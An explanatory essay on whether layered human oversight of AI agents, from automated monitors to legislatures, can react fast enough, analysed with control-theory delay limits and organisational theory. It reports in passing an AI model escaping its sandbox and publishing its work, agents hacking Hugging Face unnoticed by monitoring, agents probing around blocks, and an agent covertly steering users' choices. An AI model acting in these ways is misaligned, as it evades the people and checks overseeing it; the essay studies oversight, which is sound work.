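# Whether layered human oversight can react fast enough to fast-acting AI systems

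## What are the layers of oversight, and what would count as fast enough?

Layered oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that several bodies and mechanisms can each observe an AI system and change what it does. These oversight layers range from software that checks single actions to the legislature that writes the law. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, writing code, browsing the web and operating other software. Agents can work at superhuman speed and in large numbers, with some directing other agents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies this as a practical obstacle to effective oversight. Whether oversight is fast enough depends on how long each layer takes to correct a fault and how long the fault takes to do serious damage.

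### The six layers

The lowest layer is the automated safeguard, which blocks, slows or halts an AI system without waiting for a person. Above it are duty staff, who receive alerts and may intervene at once, then executives, the board of directors, regulators and legislatures. Accident researchers have long depicted organisations in layers like these. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places human oversight within a system of staff, management, organisations, regulators and government, similar to a six-layer framework that Jens Rasmussen published in 1997.

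| Layer | What it can observe | What it can change | How often it normally acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated safeguard | Single actions and whole sessions, during the work or shortly after | One action, or the whole run if it has the power to stop it | Continuously |
| Duty staff | Alerts and the records behind them | A running task: they can pause it or cut its access | Whenever an alert arrives |
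| Executives | Summaries, test results, incident reports | Model releases, large training runs, the rules for duty staff | Daily or weekly, sooner in an emergency |
| Board | Papers from executives, outside audits | Strategy, budgets, the choice of chief executive | At meetings weeks or months apart |
| Regulator | Company filings, incident notices, inspections | Conduct, through orders, fines and conditions | Over months, faster under emergency powers |
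| Legislature | Hearings, press reports, regulators' findings | The law, including the regulator's own powers | Over months or years |

These are ordinary working rhythms, and measured response times can be shorter or longer.

The top layers of oversight receive much less information than the bottom ones. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of them. Senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the consequential yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model. Governments see even less, at least about how much work and review companies have handed to agents, because companies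 disclose this voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet secretaries emergency authority over AI.

Some filtering is unavoidable, since no board could read 100,000 transcripts, but it makes the upper layers depend on the lower ones. If the monitors miss something, the executives, the board and the regulator will probably miss it too, until a victim or a journalist tells them.

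### The control loop

A working layer of oversight is a control loop. It measures a process, compares the result with a target, and acts to reduce the difference. A person adjusting a shower does the same. They feel the water, compare it with the temperature they want (which engineers call the set point), and turn the tap. The new mixture takes a few seconds to reach the shower head, and then they feel the water again. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as such a loop: overseers monitor the AI system, assess the risk against their goals, decide, and intervene. Every layer runs this process, and a layer that cannot deal with a risk can pass it to another.

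Feedback corrects a deviation after it has happened, as when a bather turns the tap because the water has become too hot. An advance constraint prevents the deviation whether or not anybody is paying attention, as when a plumber fits a valve that never lets scalding water through. In an AI company, feedback might be a monitor that raises an alert and an engineer who stops the agent, while an advance constraint might be never giving the agent the password to the payment system.

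Constraints set in advance need no reaction time, but someone has to know beforehand what to forbid. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fuel injection in a car engine, which runs too quickly for a person to supervise. Engineers can still control it because they can specify all the relevant conditions and set limits for each. Where the context changes or the range of possible actions is open, Manheim and Homewood consider such design impossible, at least until researchers can build reliable models of the world around the system. General-purpose agents operate under these conditions. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded its work to a public site. Such constraints are worth having, but they need to be supplemented with feedback,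 and delayed feedback has its own mathematical limits.

### Response latency and harm time

Response latency is the time from the start of a harmful deviation to the moment a layer's correction takes effect. It has five parts:

- **Detect:** a person or mechanism registers that something is wrong.
- **Escalate:** the news travels to someone with the authority to respond.
- **Decide:** that person or body works out what is happening and chooses a response.
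- **Act:** somebody carries out the choice, for instance by revoking a password or issuing an order.
- **Take effect:** the action stops the harm, which may take a while if the agent has other sessions open or a company needs days to comply.

Harm time is the time from the start of the deviation until the damage passes a stated tolerable limit. The basic test is that the five parts must add up to less than the harm time:

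*detect + escalate + decide + act + take effect < harm time*

Suppose an agent misuses a password and copies 1,000 customer records a minute, and the company has decided it can tolerate losing 60,000. The harm time is then 60 minutes. Duty staff need 15 minutes to detect the copying, 5 to escalate, 20 to decide and 10 to act, and the action takes another 5 to work. The total of 55 minutes is fast enough, although the agent will have copied 55,000 records by then. If the agent copies 2,000 records a minute, the harm time drops to 30 minutes and the same response is 25 minutes too slow. Even an instant decision would leave it too slow, because the other four steps take 35 minutes.

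The test for "fast enough" comes from the process industries. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines process safety time as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate. It adds that the response should be quick enough in the worst case. For AI oversight, the worst case is a failure at night or on a holiday, when the one person who knows the system cannot be reached.

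Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time available to respond to an alarm by dividing the gap between the alarm point and the danger point by the rate of change. In one of their cases, an alarm sounds when gas leaving a compressor reaches 80°C, and the equipment's limit is 120°C. At an illustrative rise of 4°C a minute, the operator would have ten minutes. The industry guidance they follow recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act. In all three chemical plant faults they simulated, the time available was well below that minimum, so they concluded that an alarm to a person could not count as an effective layer of protection in those cases.

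A response that finishes with only five minutes left out of sixty also has little margin. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note on automatic safety functions, cites a rule of thumb that the response should take less than half of the process safety time. Dearden finds the figure somewhat arbitrary but explains that a margin is needed because valves stick and sensors foul, which slows the system over time. Teams of people slow down for other reasons, such as too many alerts. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flags from one incident would take years to clear at 50 reviews a week (100 weeks, or about two years). They accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not by enough.

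Harm time for an AI agent has to run from the start of the deviation, even if investigators can only establish that moment afterwards. Dearden starts the clock later, when the process crosses the trip point, because nobody may know when the original fault began. That is sensible for a valve, but for an AI agent it would leave out the time before anyone or anything detected the deviation, which can be most of the delay.

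Pistillo and colleagues report a real incident at OpenAI for which most of the times are known. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. The published times do not show how much of that final period was spent deciding, acting and waiting for the action to take effect. The period made up nearly nine-tenths of the total time, and a faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes.

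### Irreversible harm and slow detection

When damage can be undone, the harm time extends to the last moment at which reversal still works, which may be hours after the mistake. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which sometimes discover a fraud after the payment but early enough to reverse it. Publishing private records on a public website can't be reversed this way, because deleting the page does not recover the copies that others have made. If even one such publication is intolerable, the harm time ends with the first one, and stopping the agent a minute later only limits further damage.

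The test is therefore stricter for irreversible harm. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that the usual emergency tools, a kill switch that halts the system and a rollback that restores an earlier state, may not be effective when agents take consequential and irreversible actions. Every feedback loop takes some time, so as the harm time approaches zero, only constraints set in advance can pass the test. The company must either withhold the permission or make the action wait for approval. Safeguards that block actions one at a time are a partial answer, because, as Pistillo and colleagues observe, agents can and do keep searching for ways around a block at machine speed.

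Because the five parts add up, one long part can fail the test by itself. If the agent in the earlier example disguised its copying as ordinary traffic and the monitor took 65 minutes to detect it, the 60-minute limit would have passed before anyone heard about it, and even a manager who could decide in ten seconds would be too late. Detection can also fail outright. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

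Faster computers will not remove all of this delay. OpenAI writes that checks on individual actions are no longer enough for models that work for hours, days or weeks, because the intent lies in the overall course of the work. If a monitor needs to see several steps before the pattern is clear, some of the time before harm occurs will already have passed.

### In, on and over the loop

A person *in the loop* must contribute before the system can produce its result, for example by approving each payment. A person *on the loop* watches a system that runs without them and can stop or correct it. A person *over the loop*, or above it, sets objectives and permissions and reviews overall results without following individual actions. Kevin Baum and Johann Laux hold that the first two roles differ in kind, with the person in the loop being a necessary part of the process and the person on the loop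 correcting it from outside. On their view, only the person on the loop performs oversight in the proper sense. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their account.

In ordinary usage, "human in the loop" has a looser meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the human in the loop as a common form of oversight and traces the idea to three fields. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In debates on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human provides data for further training. A company that promises "a human in the loop" could mean any of these, and providing training data offers no protection against an action already under way.

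When a person in the loop has to approve a payment, it does not go out while they think, so a slow approver delays the work without letting the harm begin. A person on the loop has to step in before the harm time runs out. Approval is an advance constraint applied by a person, and it takes a lot of time. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which gives the company a strong reason to take the human out. Approval also does not guarantee that the person exercises judgment. The same report describes a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was covertly promoting.

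Duty staff are mostly on the loop. Executives are usually over it, but they are in it when they approve a model's release. Boards, regulators and legislatures are nearly always over the loop, although a regulator that had to license each model would be in it for that decision.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, which laws and standards often conflate. In their terms, control is operational and happens before or during the system's work, to prevent failure. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect and repair failures and give people reasons to avoid the next one. An oversight layer in the broad sense may do either. Safeguards and duty staff mostly exercise control, and the layers above them mostly exercise oversight.

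Oversight that is meant to prevent harm needs a control to work through. A board that learns of a dangerous agent can't stop it immediately unless someone below the board has a working way to do so. Manheim and Homewood also draw on a 2017 study by Cullen and Brennan, which found that boards cannot control, monitor and oversee a company at once.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by timescale. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight covers many cases over days or weeks and leads to redesign or retraining. They add compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. They concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting agents.

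A designer who tracks an AI system's accuracy over several weeks can be fast enough even if individual errors get through, because the harm time that applies to the designer is how long such errors can continue before their total becomes intolerable. Similarly, a legislature that needs a year to act may be fast enough for a problem that builds up over five years. It can help with a leak that is over in an hour only through powers and limits it put in place beforehand.

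## What does control theory say about a slow controller and a fast process?

The test that response latency must be shorter than harm time covers a single response. Many controllers respond repeatedly, as a bather keeps adjusting the tap, and each correction uses information that is already out of date. Control theory, the study of feedback, gives exact limits on how old that information can be when a deviation grows by itself.

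### The delay limit

Suppose that some quantity has moved away from its target by an amount *x*, and that the deviation grows in proportion to its own size. A computer worm spreads like this in its early stages, because every infected machine infects others. In symbols:

*x′ = ax*

Here *x′* is the rate at which the deviation changes and *a* is its growth rate. The deviation's doubling time is 0.69/*a* (ln 2 ≈ 0.69). If it doubles every 20 minutes, its growth rate is about 0.035 per minute.

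A controller now pushes back in proportion to the deviation. Measuring, deciding and acting take a time τ, so the push at any moment depends on the deviation as it was τ ago:

*x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)*

The gain *k* is how strongly the controller pushes back per unit of deviation. With no delay, any gain above *a* makes the deviation shrink. With a delay, the controller can keep pushing after the deviation is gone.

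Suppose a deviation starts at 100 units and doubles every 20 minutes, and the controller has a delay of 40 minutes and a gain of twice the growth rate. The deviation reaches 400 by the time the first correction takes effect. It peaks at about 540 after 69 minutes and returns to zero after 102. But at that point the controller is still responding to the deviation of 40 minutes earlier, which was about 530, so it drives the quantity far past its target. After two hours the quantity is 935 units off on the other side, and the swings keep getting larger.

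A weaker or stronger push would not help here, because the delay is too long for any gain. To find the longest delay that some gain can cope with, look for the borderline case in which the quantity swings back and forth for ever at a constant size. Substituting a steady swing of frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions, *k* cos(ωτ) = *a* and *k* sin(ωτ) = ω. Dividing one by the other gives:

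*tan(ωτ) = ω/a*

If θ is the angle ωτ, this becomes tan θ = θ/(*a*τ). Between 0 and 90 degrees, tan θ is greater than θ (in radians), so the equation has a solution in that range only if *a*τ is below 1. When there is a solution, every gain between *a* and √(*a*² + ω²) brings the deviation down. As *a*τ rises towards 1, ω falls towards zero and this range of gains shrinks to nothing. Beyond that point no gain works, because weak pushes fail to stop the growth and strong ones cause growing swings.

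The delay must therefore be shorter than 1/*a*, which is about 1.44 doubling times. For a deviation that doubles every 20 minutes, the limit is just under 29 minutes.

Only the gentlest push comes near that figure. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the standard formula for the extra delay that a loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. It divides the phase margin (how much further the correction could lag, as an angle within the cycle) by the frequency at which the loop neither enlarges nor shrinks a signal. For a deviation that doubles every 20 minutes, the formula gives these results:

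| Gain, as a multiple of the growth rate | Time to halve the deviation if there were no delay | Longest delay the loop can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 200 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1.5 | 40 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |

A controller that pushes hard enough to halve the deviation in five minutes needs information less than about eight minutes old. If the information is older, the controller has to push more gently, and the deviation lasts longer.

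A controller that uses the trend of its measurements as well as their size can tolerate more delay. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proved that every controller with a fixed linear rule still has a limit when the process is unstable. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) gives that limit as 2/*a* for a single growing deviation like this one, which is about 2.9 doubling times, or 58 minutes in the example. Designers can get as close to the limit as they like in theory, but in Middleton and Miller's example the controllers near it became unstable after small errors in the strength of the correction, so the extra half hour helps much less in practice than it seems to.

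### The cost of delay within the limit

Even a stable loop can perform badly. Åström and Murray (2008) show in *Feedback Systems* that with a growth rate *a* and a delay τ, every stabilising controller has a peak amplification of at least *e*^(*a*τ). At some frequency, a steady oscillation in the measurement errors produces an oscillation at least that many times larger in the controlled quantity. The factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into the delay. In the example, it is 2 for a delay of 20 minutes, 4 for 40 minutes and 8 for an hour.

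The proof uses a function *T*(*s*), whose size at each frequency is the loop's amplification. *Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of course notes on loops with one input and one output, shows that *T* must equal 1 at *s* = *a* for the loop to be stable. The delay contributes a factor *e*^(−*s*τ) to *T*. This factor has size 1 for every steady swing, but at *s* = *a* it equals *e*^(−*a*τ), so the rest of *T* must equal *e*^(*a*τ) there. The maximum modulus principle, a theorem of complex analysis, then implies that the rest of *T* is at least this large at some real frequency, whatever the controller's design.

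Textbooks therefore recommend delays well below the theoretical limit. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, reason that a loop must respond at a rate of at least about 2*a* to stop the growth, while a delay of τ limits its rate to about 1/τ. Both conditions can hold only if *a*τ is below about 0.5. Åström and Murray arrive at a stricter limit of about 0.3. For a deviation that doubles every 20 minutes, these rules allow delays of about 14 minutes and just under 9 minutes, compared with the theoretical limit of 29 minutes.

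Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, illustrates the problem with a broomstick balanced on the palm of the hand. A short stick topples faster than a long one. A person can correct movements of up to about two cycles a second, and Stein calculates that balancing becomes dramatically harder once the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half (45 cm). The X-29, an American research aircraft, was as unstable as a one-foot stick at some speeds, so its pilots depended on automatic controls. The aircraft's structure and computers limited the speed of those controls to a little under seven times the rate at which the instability grew, whereas Stein suggests at least ten times. Several design teams failed to find a controller with the usual safety margins, and the X-29 flew only under a special exemption from those margins.

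### Limited corrective power

The calculations so far let the controller push as hard as its gain requires. A real controller has some greatest possible push, *U*. At full power the best it can achieve is:

*x′ = ax − U*

If *x* is larger than *U*/*a*, the deviation keeps growing. Suppose that attackers are taking over user accounts, that the number doubles every 20 minutes, and that duty staff can secure 10 accounts a minute. Once attackers hold about 288 accounts, they take over new ones at 10 a minute too, so above that number the staff fall behind however well they work. If the response comes 20 minutes after the count, the count has to be below 144 for the staff to catch up, and with a delay of 40 minutes it has to be below 72.

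Each extra doubling time of delay therefore halves the size of the problem that a controller can handle, and doubling the staff makes up for only one doubling time. Stein says that an unstable system under control is only *locally* stable, meaning that it recovers from small disturbances but a large enough one sends it permanently out of control. A limit on how quickly the controller can change its push has a similar effect.

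Stein's gravest example is the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, for which he gives what he calls a very simplified interpretation. The reactor was unstable at low power because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which then made more steam. The operators had brought the power well below the permitted minimum and pulled out nearly all the control rods, which slow the reaction when inserted. When the steam began to build up, the automatic controller inserted the rods available to it at full speed, but this was too little and too slow. Stein estimates that the power's doubling time during the final rise was between a third and half a second. He also finds that an automatic shutdown would have had time to save the plant at an earlier stage, but the operators had disabled the circuits that would have triggered it.

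### Regulating and halting

Regulating a process means keeping it running near its target through repeated corrections, as Chernobyl's power controller was trying to do. Halting means stopping the process altogether, and its time limit is different. The deviation grows unchecked until the halt takes effect, and then it stops growing. If the tolerable increase is *M*-fold, the halt has to take effect within this time:

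*τ < doubling time × log₂ M*

A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings. If the process doubles every 20 minutes, a company that can tolerate that increase has about 133 minutes to make a single complete halt, more than four times the 29 minutes for continuous correction. If it can tolerate only a tenfold increase, it has 66 minutes.

The 29-minute limit does not depend on how much damage is tolerable. Late corrections produce growing swings whatever the size of the original deviation, so a higher tolerance only postpones the failure. The delay affects a halt only once. People can order a halt without knowing the exact size of the deviation, and it can't overshoot, although it can be unnecessary. Halting is also consistent with Middleton and Miller's result, which covers only controllers with a fixed rule. They note that controllers whose rules change over time can in theory tolerate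 any delay.

If the company can tolerate no more than a doubling of the deviation, a halt must take effect within 20 minutes. A regulator must make its first correction within the same 20 minutes, because the deviation grows unchecked until then. Since a regulator is subject to both this damage limit and the stability limit, it has to act within the shorter of the two.

If a monitor takes an hour to raise the alert, 73 of the 133 minutes remain for the rest of the response. The OpenAI run that Pistillo and colleagues report lasted up to 168 minutes after the behaviour began. A deviation that doubled every 20 minutes would grow almost 340-fold in 168 minutes, though there is no sign that the damage in that run was doubling.

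The halt also has to be complete. If it misses one in a hundred of the rogue processes, and those keep doubling every 20 minutes, there will be as many as before the halt after 133 minutes. Even after a complete halt, growth resumes if staff restart the system without fixing the fault. Some processes also can't stop safely. A reactor can shut down and stay down, but the X-29 needed its regulator until it landed. A company that has handed essential work to AI agents may be closer to the aircraft's position, unless it keeps another way of doing that work.

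### What prediction can recover

A controller with old information can try to estimate the current state of the process from it. In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith proposed a design for this, now called the Smith predictor. It puts a mathematical model of the process inside the controller, which acts on the model's estimate of the current state instead of waiting for the delayed measurement. When the measurement arrives, the controller compares it with the model's estimate for that earlier moment and uses the difference to correct itself. With an exact model, the controller can act as strongly as if there were no delay and get the same result, only later.

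Smith's original design suits processes that settle down by themselves. With a growing deviation, any small error in the model's starting point grows too, and the estimate drifts away from reality. Later designs avoid this by recalculating the estimate from the latest measurement each time:

*estimate of x now = e^(aτ) × (x as it was τ ago) − (the effect of corrections made since then)*

With an exact model and an exactly known delay, a predictor can in principle stabilise a growing deviation at any delay, even one many doubling times long. The limit of 2/*a* still holds for a controller that has to work for every delay from zero up to the maximum. It doesn't apply to a predictor because a predictor relies on one known delay, which is hard to guarantee when the delay includes people who may be asleep or in a meeting.

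The factor *e*^(*a*τ) in the formula amplifies errors in the model as well as the measured deviation. If the deviation doubles every 20 minutes but the model assumes 22, the model predicts a 6.6-fold increase after an hour, when the true figure is 8. After two hours it predicts 44 when the true figure is 64, so the controller underestimates the problem by nearly a third. A good predictor can give the controller perhaps one or two extra doubling times, but the accuracy it needs soon becomes unrealistic.

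Advance knowledge helps much more. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the example of a commuter who has to be at work at eight and knows the journey takes half an hour. Leaving at half past seven removes the effect of the delay. Similarly, a company that knows when it will release a model can have extra staff on duty from the first minute.

A predictor cannot compensate for the delay in responding to an event it did not predict. If damage doubles every 20 minutes and the response latency is 60 minutes, an agent that finds a new way around a block will have doubled the damage three times before the first correction takes effect.

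### Cascade control

When a control loop is too slow for part of the job, engineers often put a faster loop inside it, an arrangement called cascade control. *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers* (2026) describes a machine that dries wood pulp in a stream of air. An outer loop compares the measured airflow with the flow the operators want and sets a target fan speed. An inner loop measures the fan's speed and adjusts its motor's torque to reach that target.

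The two loops deal with different disturbances. If the motor briefly loses power, the inner loop can restore the speed before the airflow changes much. If pulp clogs a duct, the fan turns at the right speed but moves less air. The inner loop cannot detect this, so the outer loop has to raise the target speed. In the same way, executives might set an AI agent's daily spending limit while an automated safeguard checks every payment. This analogy does not establish that committees behave enough like controllers for the same numbers to apply.

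Cascade control also removes the delay limit on the outer loop once a fast inner loop has stopped the growth and made the process stable. Middleton and Miller point out that a stable process has no upper limit on delay, because it stays stable even if the controller does nothing. The outer loop can therefore be far slower than 1.44 doubling times without making things worse, provided it makes its changes gently. If the inner loop fails, the outer loop has to correct the growing deviation itself, despite its long delay. Stein calls controllers of unstable systems operationally critical for this reason.

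The usual rule of thumb is that the inner loop should be about 3 to 10 times faster than the outer one. The pulp dryer uses a factor of at least five, and *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) recommends the same. Åström and Murray use ten in their design for an aircraft that takes off vertically, where the inner loop controls the aircraft's roll and the outer loop controls its sideways position. Sometimes the gap comes from the physics of the system. *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* (2022) explains that the current in an electric motor's coils changes much faster than the speed of the shaft, so a current loop inside a speed loop is automatically faster.

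### Time-scale separation

The gap in speed lets engineers analyse each loop separately. Åström and Murray first design the roll controller, then assume it works perfectly while they design the position controller. Finally, they check that the two work together, and find a phase margin of 68 degrees, above the 45 they wanted. They write that designing a single controller to do everything would be very challenging.

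The mathematics behind this shortcut is singular perturbation theory. It describes a slow variable *x₁* and a fast variable *x₂* with two equations:

*x₁′ = f₁(x₁, x₂)*

*ε·x₂′ = f₂(x₁, x₂)*

The small number ε measures how much faster the second variable moves. On the slow time scale, *x₂* seems to settle at once, so the designer can set *f₂* to zero and replace *x₂* with its settled value. On the fast time scale, *x₁* seems to stand still, so the designer can treat it as a constant. This splits one difficult problem into two easier ones, but the split is exact only in the limit where ε is zero. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) warns that conclusions about the two models may not hold for the real system, and that the designer has to make sure the time scales are far enough apart.

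A simple calculation shows why a factor of around four is often enough. Let *Tᵢ* be the time constant of the inner loop, the time in which it closes about 63% of the gap to its target. Let *Tₒ* be the time constant that the outer loop would have if the inner loop were instantaneous. In the simplest case the outer deviation *z* then obeys:

*Tᵢ·z″ + z′ + z/Tₒ = 0*

If *Tₒ* is at least four times *Tᵢ*, the deviation returns to zero without overshooting. If the two are equal, it overshoots by 16%. If *Tₒ* is a quarter of *Tᵢ*, so that the outer loop is faster than the inner one, the overshoot is 44%. The outer loop then sets new targets before the inner loop has reached the old ones, and corrects again for a deviation that the inner loop is still removing. Further delay in either loop makes the overshoot worse and can make the pair unstable.

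The situation is more serious if the outer deviation grows by itself at a rate *a*. The equation becomes:

*Tᵢ·z″ + (1 − aTᵢ)·z′ + (1/Tₒ − a)·z = 0*

The deviation dies away only if both brackets are positive. The outer loop has to push hard enough to beat the growth, and *aTᵢ* has to be below 1, which means the inner loop's time constant must be shorter than 1.44 doubling times, the same limit as before. If it is longer, a stronger push from the outer loop cannot make up for it. In oversight terms, a board that orders an immediate response gains nothing if the people carrying it out are too slow to keep up with the problem.

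When an outer loop coordinates several inner loops, the slowest inner loop limits how fast the outer loop can run. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* applies this rule to a coordinator that sends price signals to separate parts of a plant. One slow part delays the coordination of all the others, so it may be best to speed up that part first.

Some methods need less separation between the loops' time scales. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) proposes adding a term to the fast loop that accounts for how its target is about to move, and shows that this preserves stability even when both loops work on the same time scale. The method requires a formula for where the fast loop settles for each state of the slow one. In a cascade, the designers usually know this formula because they chose the targets.

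The rule of thumb sets a minimum gap between the loops' speeds but no maximum, so an outer loop a million times slower than the inner one satisfies it. The combination will be stable and easy to analyse, but anything the inner loop can't handle will go uncorrected for a very long time.

### Disturbances that an outer loop cannot correct

The best that any controller with a delay τ can do is to produce exactly the wanted result, τ late. *Limitations for SISO systems* uses this ideal case to show that a loop has little effect on disturbances faster than about 1/τ. For a disturbance that rises and falls with a period *P*, the fraction that remains after correction is:

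*2·sin(πτ/P)*

If a disturbance's period is six times the loop's delay, the correction does not reduce it. If the period is twice the delay, each correction arrives half a cycle late, when the disturbance has already reversed, and doubles it. The loop can remove 90% of a disturbance only if the period is at least about 60 times the delay. An oversight layer with a delay of one week could therefore remove most of a disturbance that lasts over a year. It would have no useful effect on one that lasts a month, and might well make it worse by reacting.

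Tuning can move this problem but can't remove it. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode proved that, in most practical loops, reducing disturbances at some frequencies increases them at others. Åström and Murray call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the surface down in one place raises it elsewhere. An unstable process makes the tradeoff worse, in proportion to its growth rate.

Many harmful events happen once rather than in cycles. If such an event ends before the outer loop can respond, the outer loop cannot reduce it and can only change the inner loop's target before the next one. A schedule of corrections worked out beforehand cannot replace a fast inner loop. Skogestad and Postlethwaite point out that corrections made without measurement can't stabilise a growing deviation, even with a perfect model, because any small error keeps growing unnoticed.

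A good inner loop can also hide slow problems from the outer one. As a fan's bearings wear out, the inner loop applies more torque to maintain the speed, so the airflow looks normal. Once the motor reaches full power, further wear slows the fan, and the outer loop can only raise the speed target, which the motor can't meet. Skogestad and Postlethwaite note that once a controller has reached its limit, the system behaves practically as if it had no feedback. Similarly, an automated safeguard that blocks ten times as many attempts as it did a month ago may produce equally reassuring reports, as long as no attempt gets through. The outer loop therefore needs to measure how much the inner loop is correcting, as well as whether it succeeds.

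## Do boards, regulators and legislatures behave like the controllers in the theory?

Engineers worked out the mathematics of delay for machines that use a fixed rule to reach a known target. A board has several aims at once, argues about them, and can change its own rules. Even so, researchers have described organisations as hierarchies of control since the 1960s. Their models help distinguish limits that apply to any slow overseer from those that apply only to machines.

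### Fast parts and slow wholes

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact weakly with each other but strongly within themselves. His example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, while the whole building takes days. If differences within a room shrink with a time constant of an hour, and differences between rooms with a time constant of a day, then after five hours less than 1% of the differences within rooms remain, but 81% of those between rooms do.

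Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it affects them only through its overall condition. In a building, for example, one thermometer per room is enough once the temperature within each room has evened out. By the same reasoning, a board could rely on summaries as long as events inside each department settle before the board looks at them.

Simon is more cautious about organisations. He thinks it "probably true" that fast changes occur in the smaller units of a society and slow ones in the larger, and he reports a general belief that more senior executives plan further ahead. He gives no measurements for either claim. He also warns that an analogy between different kinds of system can mislead if the similarities are superficial.

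AI agents could weaken the condition his argument depends on. An agent with access to many companies' systems would be a strong, fast link between organisations that used to affect each other slowly. A fault in one company could then spread to another before anyone had summarised it.

### Coordination from above

*Control of Large Scale Systems* (Mesarovic, Macko and colleagues, 1969) describes a two-level control system mathematically. Only the lower units act directly on the process. The upper unit coordinates them by changing the problem each one is trying to solve, which is necessary because their goals usually conflict with the goal of the whole system.

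In one of their examples, two lower units each affect what the other receives. Without coordination, each plans for exactly the input that suits it, so neither makes any effort, and the total cost is 2. The upper unit can reduce the total to 2/3, the minimum, by changing how heavily inputs and outputs count in each unit's costs. It finds the right changes by making a choice, comparing the inputs the lower units planned for with those they actually get, and correcting its choice.

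A board that steers its departments through budgets and bonuses works similarly. It needs several rounds to get the incentives right, and the process must stay much the same from one round to the next. IEEE's *Multilevel systems* credits a 1970 book by Mesarovic, Macko and Takahara with founding the theory, and describes each level as working on its own time scale. Mesarovic and colleagues point out that there would be no reason to have two levels if the upper unit had to solve the whole problem itself.

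### The capacity to respond

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) takes four conditions for control from the work of Ross Ashby, who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to observe its current state. A regulator that relies on quarterly filings may have a clear goal and strong powers but only outdated information about the company.

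Ashby's law of requisite variety adds a limit on capacity. A controller with few possible responses can't stabilize a process that can go wrong in many ways. Suppose there are 100 possible faults and five responses, and under any one response different faults lead to different outcomes. The controller then can't narrow the results to fewer than 20 outcomes, however quickly it acts. A board that makes ten yes-or-no decisions at a monthly meeting can choose among 1,024 combinations, which is very few if thousands of agents each need different instructions. A board in that position has to set general limits and leave individual cases to others.

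The management theorist Stafford Beer built on Ashby's law in his viable system model. He divided the work of any lasting organisation into five functions: operations, coordination between them, day-to-day control, looking outwards and ahead, and policy. Each operating unit contains all five on a smaller scale, so it can absorb most disturbances without asking its superiors. Beer also provided for urgent alarms that go straight to the top, but these shorten only the escalation step in the response latency.

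### Different speeds at different levels

Simon and Ashby wrote about systems in general. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) applied control theory to industrial accidents and traced responsibility for safety from government down to the people operating dangerous equipment. He observed that technology was changing much faster than management structures, and that legislation and regulation were changing even more slowly.

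Rasmussen cites an estimate that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules. Leveson wrote in 2004 that new technologies reached the market in two to three years and might be obsolete in five. On those figures, if regulators began writing a rule the day a product went on sale, they would finish it one to five years after the product became obsolete.

US regulators got around this delay with a "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Each company works out the details for its own equipment. The clause let regulators act without waiting for a specific rule, but the public worried that companies had too much freedom. Government agencies therefore began to require documents showing how each company met its duty. The regulator then had to judge whether the company's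 own control loop was working, but no longer had to understand every machine.

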